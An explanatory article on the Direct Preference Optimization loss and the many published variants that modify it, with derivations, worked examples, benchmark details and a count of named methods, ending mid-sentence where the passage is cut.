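# Named variants of preference optimization and the legibility of alignment research

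## Preference training and the DPO loss

Preference training is a late stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. A person or another model judges which of two answers to a prompt is better, and training shifts the model toward answers like the preferred one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a loss function for this stage, a formula whose value training reduces. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning. Other researchers have since published many altered versions with their own names, such as IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, usually presenting them as improvements. Judging what those versions change requires understanding the original loss, which takes some probability and a little algebra.

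### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes a response y to a prompt x one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). Papers often call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A model trained only on raw text often fails to answer questions at all, so developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. Unlike SFT, preference training can also use bad responses. Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser).

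Learning from such pairs requires an assumption about how the judgements arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

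Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, a property DPO relies on. Real preferences don't always fit this model, though DPO assumes they do. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that people's choices can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators disagree for lasting reasons.

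Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used the formula in two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a separate network that outputs r(x, y), by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. They then trained the policy to earn high reward, typically with an algorithm called PPO, which samples new responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy accordingly. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, however, and a policy under enough pressure finds responses that score well and read badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for straying:

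maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. E is the average over prompts and the responses that π_θ generates. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

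### The derivation

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to eliminate both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert divides the argument into four steps in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF.

The first step finds the optimal policy. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into a single average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, now of the average of

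log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence between π and the denominator if the denominator summed to 1 over all responses, which it does not. Dividing it by its own sum, the normalizer Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs the defect. It also leaves behind a term −log Z(x), but π cannot affect that term. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions are identical, and so

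π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is thus the reference policy reweighted by reward. Every extra β of reward multiplies a response's weight by e, about 2.7. The formula is impractical to compute directly because Z(x) sums over every response the model could write.

The second step solves the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

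The third step is to substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β log Z(x) term, which nobody could compute. This term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

The fourth step puts the trainable policy π_θ where the unknown optimal one stood, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The log-ratio of a response, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), measures how much more likely training has made it. Writing h for the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

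L_DPO = −log σ(βh)

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. It is the reward model's loss with β times a log-ratio in the place of the reward, which accounts for the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, remarks that readers often miss this and take DPO to be training a policy and nothing else.

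The equivalence with RLHF holds only at the optimum. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO tends to overfit more than PPO because it enforces the KL constraint only at the solution, whereas PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training. DPO is also offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, rather than on what the current policy would write.

### A worked pair

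Suppose training has made the preferred response about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rejected response about 0.37 times as likely. The log-ratios are then +2 and −1, and the gap h is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β = 0.1, βh is 0.3. The implied probability that the preferred response wins is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, h is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

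Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would produce the same loss, even though the preferred response would have become less likely than before. Lambert notes that this happens in practice, with the gap widening while the probability of the preferred response falls.

The gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change the parameters, has a readable form:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−βh) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

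Stepping against it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βh) is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong ranking. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly pull hard, and pairs that it has learned hardly pull at all. For β = 0.1:

| Gap h | Implied probability σ(βh) | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−βh) |
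|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 30 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The weight approaches zero but never gets there, so the loss always gains a little from a wider gap.

### What β and the learning rate do

The standard interpretation of β follows from the objective. A large β penalizes departure from the reference heavily and keeps the policy close to it, while a small β lets the policy move further, possibly too far. The loss's target is consistent with this interpretation. To give the preferred response a 95% chance of winning, the policy needs a log-ratio gap of about 29 when β is 0.1 and about 294 when β is 0.01.

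*SP^2DPO* (2026), however, which proposes a separate β for each pair, describes the opposite effect, with larger values enforcing stronger updates and smaller ones tying the policy more tightly to the reference. Both descriptions have a basis in the formula for the gradient, where β scales the gap inside σ and also multiplies the whole expression. At the start of training, where h = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step of plain gradient descent.

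In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at one learning rate with several values of β and measured how far each run ended from the reference. The KL divergence rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, consistent with the textbook reading that a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. At still smaller values, the gradients were so weak that the policy stayed near its starting point. If updates effectively stop once the slope falls below some tolerance τ, the final gap is (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1), which peaks when β is about 4.6τ and vanishes at 2τ. The effect is visible in these runs because they used plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common optimizer, rescales its steps and hides much of the effect until β is very small. The textbook reading therefore describes where training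 is heading better than it predicts where a finite run stops.

The double role also makes loss values hard to interpret. The policy in the worked example has a loss of 0.55 at β = 0.1, but the same policy would have a loss of 0.68 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov shows runs whose loss curves nearly coincide even though their distances from the reference differ several-fold.

DPO's results depend heavily on the learning rate and β. The learning rate sets the size of each update, while β, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026), governs the trade-off between fitting the preference pairs and staying near the reference model. DPO needs unusually low learning rates, and Lambert attributes part of the delay between its publication and its first successes to the time people took to discover this. The original paper's defaults were β = 0.1 and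 a learning rate of 1e-6. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), whose October 2023 chat model made DPO popular, kept β at 0.1 and used a learning rate of 5e-7, a fortieth of its rate for SFT.

### The data and the tests

Much of the research on DPO and its variants trains on one dataset, *UltraFeedback*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it with GPT-4 in place of human annotators, whose work was too costly. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public sources. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, and had each one write an answer. GPT-4 then graded the four answers together, to keep the scores consistent, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

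To turn UltraFeedback's four graded answers into a preference pair, Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest mean grade as the preferred response and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the rejected one. They avoided always picking the worst answer in order to keep the pairs varied and the task harder. In most DPO work, "UltraFeedback" refers to this "binarized" version. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes that training on it is distillation from stronger models, since language models supplied both the answers and the grades. The data therefore reflect GPT-4's preferences as a judge, including its known liking for long answers.

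The tests use the same kind of judge. In AlpacaEval 2, the model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge, giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. (The first version used a much weaker baseline, so a model could win 90% of the time, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.) Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate is easily changed by answer length. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

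Their remedy is a regression. It models the judge's preference as

σ( θ + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + ψ · γ_x )

where θ stands for the quality of the tested model relative to the baseline, φ for the effect of length, and ψ · γ_x for the difficulty of instruction x. Once the regression has fitted these terms to the judge's verdicts, setting the length difference to zero yields an estimate of the win rate the model would have had with answers as long as the baseline's. Under this length control the swing from 22.9% to 64.3% shrinks to between 41.9% and 51.6%, so some sensitivity survives. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that lost most rank were open ones that had gone through preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been collecting points for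 length.

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder questions, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected from 200,000 Chatbot Arena user prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt for qualities such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The Bradley-Terry model converts the 1,000 verdicts into a score. Evaluating a model costs about $20. In a test on twenty leading models of early 2024, the confidence intervals of 87.4% of pairs did not overlap, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Those models came from different developers and varied widely in ability, whereas copies of one model trained with two similar losses are likely to score much closer together.

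GSM8K needs no judge because only the final answer counts, though this means that faulty reasoning can pass if it happens to reach the right number. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) commissioned 8,500 school arithmetic problems from human writers and set 1,000 aside for testing. Each problem takes between two and eight steps. In a typical one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person eats (six). GSM8K scores measure something quite different from a judge's preference, so a loss that improves one may do nothing for the other.

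### Why DPO invited imitation

Given the summed log-probabilities of both responses under both models, the whole method fits in two lines of code:

```
h = (logp_w - ref_logp_w) - (logp_l - ref_logp_l)
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * h).mean()
```

DPO doesn't train a reward model or generate text during training. Because the reference policy never changes, a program can compute its log-probabilities once in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory. Tunstall and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size trained with RLHF on a large body of human feedback. It scored slightly below Llama 2 Chat on AlpacaEval and was weak at mathematics and code. But a university laboratory could afford the method, and many groups in 2023 had been struggling to get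 RLHF to run at all.

A researcher with an idea about preference learning could now edit the second line, train overnight on a public dataset and have a judge model score the result for the price of a dinner. An improvement to the loss would also have practical value, because developers still use DPO. Lambert's examples include Olmo 3, an open model from November 2025, though Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model rather than the best one.

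So many improvements to DPO have appeared that, according to Raheja and Pochhi, practitioners have no clear guidance on which method to choose. Anyone choosing has to ask whether the variants differ from DPO and from one another, whether they are better, and whether a reader of the published papers can tell.

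## The parts of the loss that variants change, and how many variants there are

Written out in full, the DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) + log π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Almost every symbol in this formula is a decision that somebody has since made differently. The function −log σ could be another function, π_ref another model or none at all, and the log-probabilities could be averages instead of sums. β could change from pair to pair. The formula also takes it for granted that the labels are right, that responses come in pairs and that the loss needs no further term. A typical variant alters one or two of these things and comes with a specific complaint about DPO. Several of the complaints are correct. (Below, π(y) is short for π_θ(y|x), and s_w and s_l are the two log-ratios, so that h = s_w − s_l.)

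### The link function

The link function turns the scaled gap βh into a loss. DPO's link function follows from the Bradley-Terry model, but training also works with others. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) write the family of losses as f(βh). Setting f(z) = −log σ(z) gives DPO, (z − 1)² gives IPO, and the hinge, max(0, 1 − z), gives SLiC.

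*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) on how DPO handles unanimous preferences. The Bradley-Terry model can express "always preferred" only as an infinite difference in reward. If every annotator prefers one response, DPO's optimal policy therefore gives the other a probability of zero whatever the value of β, and regularization toward the reference policy has no effect. People seldom agree so completely, but small samples can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people would prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and in a dataset with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because reward models underfit in practice and so never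 reach such extreme values. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the problem in this way.

Their cure is to maximize the probability of winning instead of its log-odds. In log-odds, moving from 98% to 99% counts for nearly 18 times as much as moving from 50% to 51%, whereas in plain probability the two steps count the same. The loss for a pair becomes

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ does the work of β. The derivation counts each pair in both orders, with a target gap of 1/τ for one order and 0 for the other, and the best compromise lies halfway. With τ = 0.1 the target is a gap of 5. The loss pushes a policy that overshoots the target back toward it, which DPO's loss never does.

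IPO's formula varies between papers, so the same β can set a different target gap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βh − ½)², for which the target gap at β = 0.1 is also 5. Lu and colleagues use (βh − 1)², for which the target gap at the same β is 10.

The hinge comes from SLiC-HF, which Zhao and colleagues published at about the same time as DPO:

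max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y*)

SLiC's hinge loss is flat once the preferred response leads by δ, so pairs that the policy has learned stop contributing to the gradient. In the form max(0, 1 − βh) with β = 0.1, the gradient with respect to h is constant until h reaches 10 and zero after that. The original SLiC-HF has no reference policy and adds an SFT term on a good response y*, so what later comparisons call "SLiC" sometimes shares only the hinge with it.

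### The reference policy

A reference policy takes up memory and requires an extra pass over the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping it saves 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance, as Lambert recommends, also saves most of that memory, so memory alone is a weak reason for a new loss.

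Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) removes the reference by assuming it away. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the step as putting a uniform distribution in the reference's place. A uniform distribution gives both responses the same probability, so the two π_ref terms cancel:

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π(y_w) − β log π(y_l) ) − λ log π(y_w)

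The last term keeps the policy close to the preferred responses now that no reference anchors it.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives a better reason to drop the reference model than saving memory. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference, but the model generates text using only its own probabilities. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response e^10 times as likely as the preferred one. A policy that reduces this ratio to e^7 has a gap of 3, so it ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure even though it still favors the rejected response. In the paper's experiments, after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore scores a response by the policy's own average log-probability.

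One objection to dropping the reference model is that nothing then stops the policy from drifting. Meng and colleagues reply that a small learning rate and varied data keep the policy close to the starting model in practice, and they measured a low KL divergence between the two. The *Guide* still rates SimPO as less stable than DPO under aggressive training. TR-DPO keeps the reference model but updates it during training, either by gradually blending in the policy or by periodically replacing the reference with it, according to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (a different survey with the same title).

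### Length and the target margin

SimPO makes two further changes. It divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, |y|, and it demands a lead of at least γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ )

Every additional token lowers a sequence's probability, so summed log-probabilities favour short responses. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −240, while a rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −150. The preferred response trails by 90 when log-probabilities are summed, and a loss without a reference would have to raise its probability enormously to put it ahead. When they are averaged per token, the preferred response already leads, with −1.2 against −1.5. Multiplying this lead of 0.3 by β = 2 gives 0.6, and subtracting a margin of γ = 0.5 leaves 0.1. The loss is then 0.64, compared with 0.44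 without the margin.

Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, at least twenty times the usual value for DPO, because a per-token average is much smaller than a sum. They found that without dividing by length, the model tended toward long, poor answers. Raising γ improved the output up to a point and then harmed it.

R-DPO, from Park and colleagues, keeps the reference and the sums but charges for length. It subtracts α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, and the usual derivation then gives

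L_R-DPO = −log σ( βh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

If the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and α is 0.01, the extra term is 1, so even an untrained policy (h = 0) gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.73. Because length already accounts for much of the preference, the gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27. Xiao and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, which would turn the penalty on length into a bonus.

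### Wrong labels

DPO treats each label as true. Suppose instead that a fraction ε of the labels are the wrong way round. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, spreads its bets:

L_cDPO = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

This loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1 that is a gap of about 22, so cDPO, like IPO, has a finite target. (The cDPO in Xiao and colleagues' survey is an unrelated method that penalizes critical tokens.)

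Robust DPO, or rDPO, starts from the observation that noisy labels bias the DPO loss, and corrects the bias exactly:

L_rDPO = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, since the terms for the wrong order cancel. Its formula differs from cDPO's by one sign and a divisor, but when the policy already ranks a pair with confidence, cDPO narrows the gap while rDPO keeps pushing to widen it. For ε = 0.1, that push levels off at an eighth of β. Someone who expects noisy labels could reasonably choose either loss, and both require a guess at ε.

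### An added SFT term

A direct remedy for the falling probability of preferred responses is to add a term that raises it. CPO's last term has this effect. So does the first term of ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), from Hong and colleagues, which combines SFT and preference training in a single stage with no reference:

L_ORPO = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log [p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log [p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))] )

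Here p(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the two responses above, p is 0.30 and 0.22, the odds are 0.43 and 0.29, and the difference between the log odds is 0.41. The SFT term contributes 1.2 to the loss and the preference term contributes 0.51λ, so when λ is small, ORPO is close to SFT with a slight adjustment toward the preferred response.

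Xiao and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team at Meta also added such a term to DPO for stability and excluded special tokens from the loss, but the result was still called DPO.

### Scoring responses separately

Pairs are expensive to collect, whereas products gather single verdicts, such as a thumbs up or down, all the time. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only such verdicts. For a response with log-ratio s, the loss is

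- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s − z_0))) if the response is desirable
- λ_U · σ(β(s − z_0)) if it is undesirable

The reference point z_0 estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, so a response counts as a gain only if training has raised its log-probability by more than the policy has moved overall. The name KTO refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than gains. The two λ weights can express that asymmetry or make up for a dataset with few good examples. The slope of σ is steepest at z_0 and flattens on both sides, so a good response has little effect on training if the policy scores it very low, whereas DPO updates most strongly on badly ranked pairs. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also means the policy learns less from examples that are correctly labeled but difficult.

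The comparison table in *SimPO* gives KTO's term for rejected responses the wrong sign. Training with the loss as printed would make those responses more likely.

Other pointwise losses do use pairs but push each response by itself, again to stop the preferred one from sinking. APO-zero, a form of Anchored Preference Optimization, has the loss 1 − σ(βs_w) + σ(βs_l), which falls only when the preferred response rises or the rejected one drops. Its sibling APO-down lowers both, the rejected one faster, for data whose preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes. NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) adds an explicit brake:

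L_NCA = −log σ(βs_w) − ½ log σ(−βs_w) − ½ log σ(−βs_l)

For the preferred response, the first two terms balance when σ(βs_w) = 2/3, so its log-ratio has a positive, finite target of about 0.69/β. Cal-DPO keeps DPO's pairwise loss and adds a calibration term, which Liu and colleagues describe as tying the implicit rewards to the scale of the true rewards.

### Weights and a changing β

DPO uses one β for every pair. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce the result that cast doubt on this. On pairs whose two responses were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. On pairs that were far apart, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%. β-DPO, the method behind those figures, adjusts the coefficient as training goes on:

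β_i = β_0 · [1 + α(M_i − M_0)], where M_i = β_0 · h_i

M_0 is a baseline for the scaled gap, and pairs with a gap above it get a larger β. The formula has a subscript for each pair, but Xiao and colleagues describe the adjustment as working on whole batches, which reduces the effect of odd examples.

Other methods keep β unchanged and multiply the loss by a weight. OPTune's weight is σ(β_2 · (r_w − r_l)), where r_w and r_l are scores from a reward model, so pairs with a larger gap between the scores count for more. WPO (Weighted Preference Optimization) gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to generate, to make offline data resemble online data. Researchers disagree about which pairs should count for more, and DPO's gradient already favours the ones that the policy gets wrong.

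### Combinations

The changes are largely independent of one another, so the number of possible losses is the product of the number of options for each change. Three link functions (logistic, squared, hinge), three kinds of reference (fixed, moving, none), three treatments of length (sum, average, penalty) and three ways of handling labels (trust, smooth, correct) give 81 losses. Including or omitting a margin doubles the number to 162, and including or omitting an SFT term doubles it again to 324. The choice between equal weights, unequal weights and an adaptive β triples the total to 972, including DPO. This count excludes the pointwise losses.

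Many of the 972 combinations would be pointless, and some would be duplicates. For instance, adding a margin to the hinge has the same effect as changing β and the learning rate. Still, the unpublished combinations outnumber the published methods. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* sorts existing losses by base policy, loss function and regularizer. Its table has three base policies, four specific types of loss function, and either a regularizer or none, which makes 24 possible combinations. Seven of them have names in the table. A researcher can make a new variant by changing one part of the loss, or several at once, as RainbowPO did in 2024.

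### Counting the names

The number of variants depends on what counts as one. The lists below use different rules for what to count, so differences between their totals don't show how the number has grown over time.

| List | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, May 2024 | Losses other than DPO in the comparison table | 8 |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2025 | Named methods in the taxonomy, other than DPO | 137 |
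| Liu and colleagues, March 2025 | Methods tested, other than DPO | 8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, version covering work to September 2025 | Losses with a printed formula, other than DPO and PPO | at least 19 |
| Jang and colleagues, March 2026 | Rival methods tested, other than DPO | 10 |

The total of 137 includes each method once, with separate entries for different methods that share an acronym. Some of these methods are not losses, such as PerpCorrect, which repairs the labels in the dataset, and Curri-DPO, which sorts the pairs from easy to hard. The part of the taxonomy that deals with data contains 68 of the 137 methods. It covers the data's quality, its format, and the unit to which a preference applies. For example, Step-DPO compares single steps of reasoning, TDPO works on tokens, and LiPO ranks whole lists of responses.

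The number of methods tested side by side has hardly changed. Liu and colleagues tested DPO and eight others, the same nine losses that Meng and colleagues had compared a year earlier. The survey describes each of the remaining methods in a sentence or two, without a common test.

More named variants appeared in 2025. In March, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proposed a method that treats alignment as a game between policies. In June, *MDPO* (2025) adapted SimPO to mathematical reasoning at several levels of detail. In October, *A-IPO* (2025) added the term λ · sim(y, I) to DPO's implicit reward. The term measures how well a response y matches the user's inferred intent I.

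### The variants of 2026

By 2026 much of the repair work concerned SimPO instead of DPO. In February, Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, objected that SimPO, like DPO, can leave the preferred response less likely than before. They also argued that rejected responses usually contain a good deal of correct grammar and sound reasoning, which training then destroys. Their loss has three terms and no reference:

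- −λ_w log π(y_w), an SFT term
- λ_l times the average, over the tokens t of the rejected response, of softplus(−log π(t) − δ)^p
- λ_d · max(0, m_h − Δ) · σ(−κ(Δ − m_s)), where Δ = log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)

SLIME's SFT term is the same as CPO's, and its last term is a hinge with a smooth gate. The middle term is new and sets a soft lower limit on the probability of each rejected token. (Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is a rounded version of max(0, z).) At the published settings, a rejected token with a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.01 incurs about 2.1. SLIME has eight adjustable numbers, compared with one, β, in DPO.

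IRPO, published at the EACL conference in March, starts from the opposite worry. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, count the settings that each rival needs apart from the learning rate: one for DPO and IPO, two for SimPO, CPO and R-DPO, three for KTO. They want SimPO's results at DPO's tuning cost, so they replace the fixed margin γ with one that a second network supplies. This discriminator learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, and d(y) is the probability it gives to "preferred". The margin for a pair is then

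γ' = β log [ d(y_w)/(1 − d(y_w)) ] − β log [ d(y_l)/(1 − d(y_l)) ]

If d is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the margin is about 1.8β. Pairs that are easier to tell apart get a larger margin. In the loss, the discriminator's odds take the exact place of DPO's π_ref, so IRPO can also be read as DPO with an unusual reference. IRPO removes one setting but requires training another model. A small one sufficed in some of the experiments, where a discriminator with 1 billion parameters was used for a policy with 8 billion.

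Fan and colleagues, in May, had the same complaint about tuning and put numbers to it. With β = 2 on pairs of similar quality, a SimPO model won 3.2% of comparisons at γ = 6 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On pairs that were far apart, with β = 10, the same change in γ moved the win rate by little more than one point. Since a good γ depends on the dataset, ξ-DPO measures the lead as a proportion. With a_w and a_l for the two average log-probabilities, the loss is

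L_ξ-DPO = LeakyReLU( ξ − (a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l| )²

Multiplying both averages by β would not change the ratio, so the loss doesn't need β. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. For the earlier pair, with averages of −1.2 and −1.5, it is 0.3/2.7, or 0.11. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so the loss only weakly pulls back pairs that have passed the target. To set ξ, the user computes the ratio for every pair before training and takes a high percentile. This is between the 90th and 95th if a strong reward model chose the pairs, and higher if a weaker one did. Setting ξ this way is easier than a blind search over two numbers, but the user still has to choose the percentile.

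### Losses written by a language model

In 2024 Lu and colleagues automated the whole procedure. They gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known losses and asked for a new one. Each reply contained a line of reasoning, a name for the new loss and its code. Their program checked that the code ran and returned any error message to GPT-4. It then used the loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on a public set of about 7,000 pairs, with hyperparameters that suited DPO. Finally, it scored the trained model on MT-Bench and added the score to the prompt for the next round.

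After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues catalogued the seven best. They carry names such as Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss and Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss. Behind the second of these names is the DPO loss multiplied by 0.9, with half weight for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, the very pairs on which DPO concentrates. The loss they chose to promote, under the name DiscoPOP, mixes DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. With z = βh and a temperature τ, it is

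L_DiscoPOP = (1 − σ(z/τ)) · (−log σ(z)) + σ(z/τ) · e^(−z)

Badly ranked pairs get DPO's loss, and well-ranked pairs get the exponential loss. The resulting curve is not convex, and human designers had generally avoided non-convex losses.

All seven losses necessarily beat DPO on MT-Bench, because they were selected for their scores on it. They scored from 7.90 to 7.98, against 7.89 for DPO. The publicly released model trained with the same DPO recipe scored 7.81, so two runs of one loss differed by almost as much as the best new loss differed from DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which was not used for selection, three of the seven had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO, including the top scorer on MT-Bench. DiscoPOP reached 14.8%, compared with 12.8% for the researchers' own DPO run and 14.7% for the released DPO model. Its lead was clearer when each model was compared directly with the SFT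 model, where it reached 65.2%, against 63.3% and 59.9% for the two DPO models respectively.

The search found losses at least as good as those people had published, which counts against the idea that each new variant reflects a rare insight. It also shows that by 2024, one prompt and one short training run could produce a plausible variant, with an idea, a name, working code and a score slightly above DPO's.

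### The same growth among online methods

A similar family has grown up around Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO is online. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training raises the probability of the better ones. PPO needs a separate network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer ought to have been. GRPO uses the group for this and gives answer i the advantage

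A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

As with DPO, each part of the recipe has attracted its own repair:

- Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, and also a division by length that lets long wrong answers off lightly. The advantages in the example become 0.75 and −0.25.
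- DAPO, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) spells out as Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization, loosens the upper limit on how fast a token's probability may rise and skips questions whose answers all earn the same reward, since every advantage is then zero.
- GSPO replaces the separate probability ratios that GRPO computes for each token with a single ratio for the whole answer. Afanasyev and Iov attribute the change to noise that builds up over long answers, especially in models that route tokens to different sub-networks.
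- CISPO limits the weight of a token whose probability has changed a great deal, where PPO and GRPO may drop that token from the update.

Two related methods, RLOO and REINFORCE++, differ only in the baseline. RLOO compares each answer with the mean of the others in its group, which gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −0.33. REINFORCE++ normalizes over the entire training batch because dividing by the standard deviation of a group as small as four biases the estimate, as Afanasyev and Iov explain. GSPO computes its ratio for the whole answer as the exponential of an average over tokens, the same length normalization that SimPO added to DPO a year earlier.

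## When two losses are the same

GSPO and SimPO both average over tokens, but nobody would mistake one for the other. Some other methods with separate names are much closer relatives, and several papers offer proofs that certain pairs coincide. These proofs use the word "same" for at least four different relations:

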